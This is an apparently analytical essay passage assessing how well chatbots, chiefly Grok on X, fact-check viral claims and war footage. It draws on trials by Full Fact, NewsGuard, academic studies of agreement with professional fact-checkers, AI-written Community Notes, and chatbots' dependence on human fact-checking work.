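Full Fact also ran a more systematic trial. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutrally worded question to several chatbots just before publishing each fact-check, and asked again afterwards. They used Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models, and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Some entries cover the same mistake by several chatbots, and 26 involve Grok. Other models made mistakes similar to Grok's in May 2025. ChatGPT, for example, accepted a video-game clip of a jet being shot down as real footage of Israel's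 missile defences. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used the API instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos. The second objection is serious because a chatbot that cannot open a link may be answering from the wording of the question alone. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could find the published corrections. The retest is therefore weak evidence of how Gemini would have answered before anyone had published a correction.

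A more recent error is harder to blame on missing facts. On 24 September 2026 Trump hosted a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and an altered photograph that seemed to show Musk balancing cutlery on his finger soon spread. Novak (2026) asked Grok about it for *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, an article on the technology site Gizmodo. Grok said it was sure the picture was real, because the people, clothing and room "all line up with the documented event". The dinner was well documented, but that did not show that the photograph was unaltered.

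Getty Images had the unaltered original online. ChatGPT and Gemini both identified the altered version as fake, and Gemini pointed to the warped fork and spoon in Musk's hand. Microsoft's Copilot said there was not enough evidence to decide. One photograph is not enough to rank these three chatbots and Grok, but the two correct answers show that chatbots available at the time could do the task.

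## The case for chatbot fact-checks and where the two sides part

Defenders of chatbot fact-checking argue that it covers posts nobody else checks. Users ask Grok about far more posts than human fact-checkers could handle, and it replies within minutes. On ordinary claims, its verdicts match those of professionals almost as often as professionals match each other. Grok could therefore be wrong about the Khartoum airport footage and still leave users better off on average than without it.

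### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests on X to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These were 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two chatbots. A revised version from September 2026 lowers the count to 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide. Each would have had to answer about 3,500 of the requests to handle them all, though many requests concern the same post.

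The first version compared Grok's verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. In the revised version, three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts, and the figures were 57.9 and 59.3 percent. The gap shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, but more than half of that change occurred because the humans agreed with each other less. The two versions may also have tested Grok in different ways. In the first, Grok did better through the API than as the bot on X, and Wack and Warren attribute the newer figure to "Grok-3" without specifying whether they mean the API or the bot.

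If professional fact-checkers disagree on four posts in ten, nobody can expect Grok to agree with all of them. But similar rates of disagreement can involve very different mistakes. Two fact-checkers might differ over whether an exaggerated statistic is false or only misleading, while Grok mistakes a fire in Nepal for an attack on India.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to Perplexity's. The experiment is good evidence that chatbot fact-checks can persuade people, so a wrong one can do damage. It does not show how Indians and Pakistanis would respond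 to fact-checks about their own war.

### State propaganda and AI-written notes

Chatbots also did well in a test on state propaganda, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. In July 2026 NewsGuard asked six chatbots, including Grok, two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies since December 2025. One question was neutral and the other assumed that the story was true. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

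On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. A response counted only if it corrected the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR also found that the chatbots failed less often than search engines, which were counted as failing if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. This supports the defenders, since many users would otherwise try a search engine. However, some of the stories had circulated for months, which gave corrections time to appear, and the questions were about written claims. A Google spokesperson also called the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

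Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better. That advice failed at least once with war footage, when Grok stood by its false identification of the Minab school video after a user objected.

Other evidence comes from Community Notes, which X opened to AI writers in September 2025. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such writer for three months from November 2025. Grok searched the web and X for evidence about a post that users had flagged, and GPT-5 mini decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system published 1,614 notes. The researchers used 108,169 ratings from Community Notes contributors to compare them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts.

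Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than human-written ones on a 100-point scale. Left-leaning raters favoured the AI notes by nearly as much, but right-leaning raters scored the two almost equally. Raters credited the AI notes with better sources and more neutral language, but also called them unnecessary more often, partly because the system took jokes literally. The ratings measure how helpful contributors found a note, not whether it was correct. When raters marked a note unfavourably, they called it incorrect about as often for AI notes as for human ones.

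AI writers have since become a large part of Community Notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that AI writers have raised the number of notes rated helpful each day by 86 percent, and that 42 percent of posts with a helpful note have only AI notes. The researchers are assessing their own product, since they work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built the largest of these AI writers. However, X publishes the underlying data.

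This is better evidence for AI notes than for Grok's replies. People rate an AI note before the public sees it, but Grok's replies to tagged questions appear without prior review. In R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, only 18.0 percent of AI notes became visible, though that was double the 8.9 percent for human notes.

### What users would have had without Grok

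Critics tend to compare Grok with a careful fact-checker, while defenders compare it with whatever else a user could have consulted at the time, which was often nothing. Bobek and colleagues provide the best data on this question because their dataset of 169,137 exchanges with Grok runs from 7 March to 28 May 2025, which covers the whole conflict.

Their median times can be turned into a timeline for a post published at 8 pm:

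| Event | Median time after the post | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks Grok to verify the post | 6.03 hours | 2:02 am |
| Grok replies | 2.68 minutes after the request | 2:05 am |
| A contributor writes the first Community Note | 10 hours | 6 am |
| Raters find a note helpful, and it becomes visible | 21 hours | 5 pm |

Grok therefore answers about 15 hours before a correction appears under the post. Most of the wait for its answer is the six hours users take to ask. The medians come from different sets of posts, so few posts would have followed this exact schedule.

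The last two rows apply to few posts. Only about 10 percent of the posts that users asked Grok to verify received any note, and 2.2 percent received a helpful one, so the other 98 percent never got a visible correction from Community Notes. This fits ISD's examples from the conflict, in which notes arrived late or never. Displayed notes were still rare in early 2026, when Wack and Warren found them on 3.3 percent of the posts that users had asked Grok about. Of the posts on which Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged 51.4 percent to be true. If those verdicts are mostly right, Grok reassures many people who doubt accurate posts, which Community Notes cannot do.

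But a user with no answer can still suspend judgement, and a false confirmation makes that less likely. Users could also run a reverse image search instead of relying on Grok or Community Notes. Such searches led fact-checkers to older material for most of the seven clips from May 2025. They are free and take a few minutes, though the user has to know how to run one on a video frame.

The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. A typical reply therefore helped or misled few people, whereas a visible note reaches everyone who sees the post. A few replies spread much further, including the anaconda verdict that users cited as proof.

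An experiment could determine whether Grok leaves users better off. Researchers would show people wartime clips of known origin and randomly assign each person Grok's reply, a search engine, a reverse image search or no help. They would measure what people believed about the clips and whether they wanted to share them. Defenders would be right if people given Grok's reply did better than those with no help, and would have a much stronger case if that group also did better than those using either kind of search.

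### Whether the averages apply to war footage

Most of the evidence in Grok's favour concerns written claims. In Wack and Warren's sample, 89.8 percent of answered requests were about whether a stated fact was true, 4.6 percent were about quotations, and only 5 percent were about whether an image or video was authentic.

Because so few of the questions are about footage, Grok could get every one of them wrong and still have a respectable average. If it answered 60 percent of all other questions correctly, its overall accuracy would be 0.95 × 60, or 57 percent, only three points lower.

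Questions about footage probably make up more than 5 percent of requests, and their share would probably rise during a war. Wack and Warren collected requests containing phrases such as "is this true" and "is this correct", but not "is this real", a natural way to ask about a video. The share doesn't measure how well Grok answers such questions.

Li and Bakker's trial offers some indirect evidence. The advantage of their AI notes over human ones was largest on text-only posts, smaller on posts with images and smallest on posts with video. On posts about AI-generated content, the AI notes had little or no advantage. The researchers point out that their system had no reverse image search or specialised tool for detecting AI content, and they suggest adding both. Their results cover only one system and compare it only with human notes.

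R Street Institute found that, among notes on war and conflict that received a final rating, AI notes succeeded more often than human notes, by a wider margin than on most other topics. But the institute sorted notes by keywords, so this category mixes questions about footage with claims about casualties, weapons or diplomacy. The AI writers could also choose which posts to write about, whereas Grok has to respond to whatever clip a user tags it under.

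The news site Indicator takes a position between the two sides. It accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts, and it uses requests to Grok to find possible viral misinformation, but advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news or images of conflict. This is sensible, because a request can be a useful sign that people doubt a post even when Grok's answer is wrong.

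To find out whether the averages apply, researchers would have to collect clips, including genuine ones, as they spread in the next conflict. They would tag Grok on X several times about each clip, before anyone had published a fact-check, and save the replies. Once investigators had established where each clip came from, the researchers could count how often Grok accepted false footage and how often it rejected genuine footage, separately for miscaptioned clips, game footage and deepfakes. Full Fact's trial came close to this design but yields no error rate. If Grok did about as well on footage as on written claims, the critics would lose their main reason for treating war footage as a special case.

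### Whether chatbots replace human checkers or depend on them

Grok could also change how much checking people do. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Indicator reports that note requests, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below that projection in the three months after the launch. Renault and colleagues also noticed a large drop in proposed notes. They suspect that chatbots substitute for Community Notes but say their data cannot show a causal effect.

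Zhou and Hou's comparison has the same difficulty, because anything else that changed on X in the spring of 2025 would also show up as a departure from the projected trend. Bobek and colleagues compared individual posts and found no significant link between the number of Grok requests and the chance of a note request or a helpful note. Grok could still have drawn contributors away from the programme as a whole, which a comparison between posts would miss.

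R Street Institute found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, even as AI notes multiplied, and concluded that AI writers did not seem to displace human ones. However, those figures begin six months after Grok's launch, so they would not show an earlier fall. AI writers were also producing a growing share of the notes that readers saw. Indicator found that eight of them wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

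Clear evidence also shows that Grok uses human fact-checkers' work. ASL19, the organisation behind the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, counted Grok's references to the site during the 2026 war in Iran. Grok mentioned it three times on 27 February, 147 times on 28 February, when the war began, and 214 times on 1 March. By 8 April the count had reached 560, in 17 languages. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations during the war, and Grok brought some of the site's findings to people who could not read Persian.

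The count does not show how many of those replies were correct, or how often Grok failed to use a relevant fact-check. Factnameh began verifying footage of the Minab school within hours of the strike, yet Grok was still misidentifying the video for some users the next day. Grok may also be unable to read some fact-checkers' websites. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6 percent of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6 percent did not know whether they did.

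An experiment with written claims shows how much a finished fact-check can help. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models, none of them Grok, on more than 6,000 claims already rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each model had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models with macro F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (P), the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, with recall (R), the share of claims with that label that the model found:

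F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average F1 score over the six labels, and a perfect score is 1. Standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 using only what they had learned in training. When the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. The summaries improved scores by an average of 233 percent across all the models. Web search alone raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but did not help Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited sources.

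The summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was almost always among those supplied, so a model could score well by finding it and copying its label. DeVerna and colleagues show that chatbots can pass on a human verdict, but not that chatbots could work one out from raw evidence. The study also did not test breaking news. DFRLab saw a similar effect in a real war, when Grok began citing a Community Note about the false airport video soon after the note appeared.

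If chatbots depend on published fact-checks, they will get worse as fact-checkers close. Ryan counted ten new fact-checking projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped posting, amid funding problems. Nobody has shown that chatbots caused these closures, but an answer from Grok gives readers less reason to visit the site that did the work. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought AI note writers should support professional fact-checking, not replace it. They have an interest in that view, but DeVerna and colleagues' results support it.

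In March 2026, X limited Grok's replies to paying subscribers, which gives researchers a way to test whether the chatbot replaces human checking. If Grok had been drawing people away from Community Notes, users who lost access should have requested and written more notes afterwards than subscribers who kept it. Researchers could also measure how much a chatbot relies on fact-checkers by removing their pages from its search results and asking it about the same clips again. A large fall in accuracy would show that the chatbot relies on them, even if it also takes away their readers.
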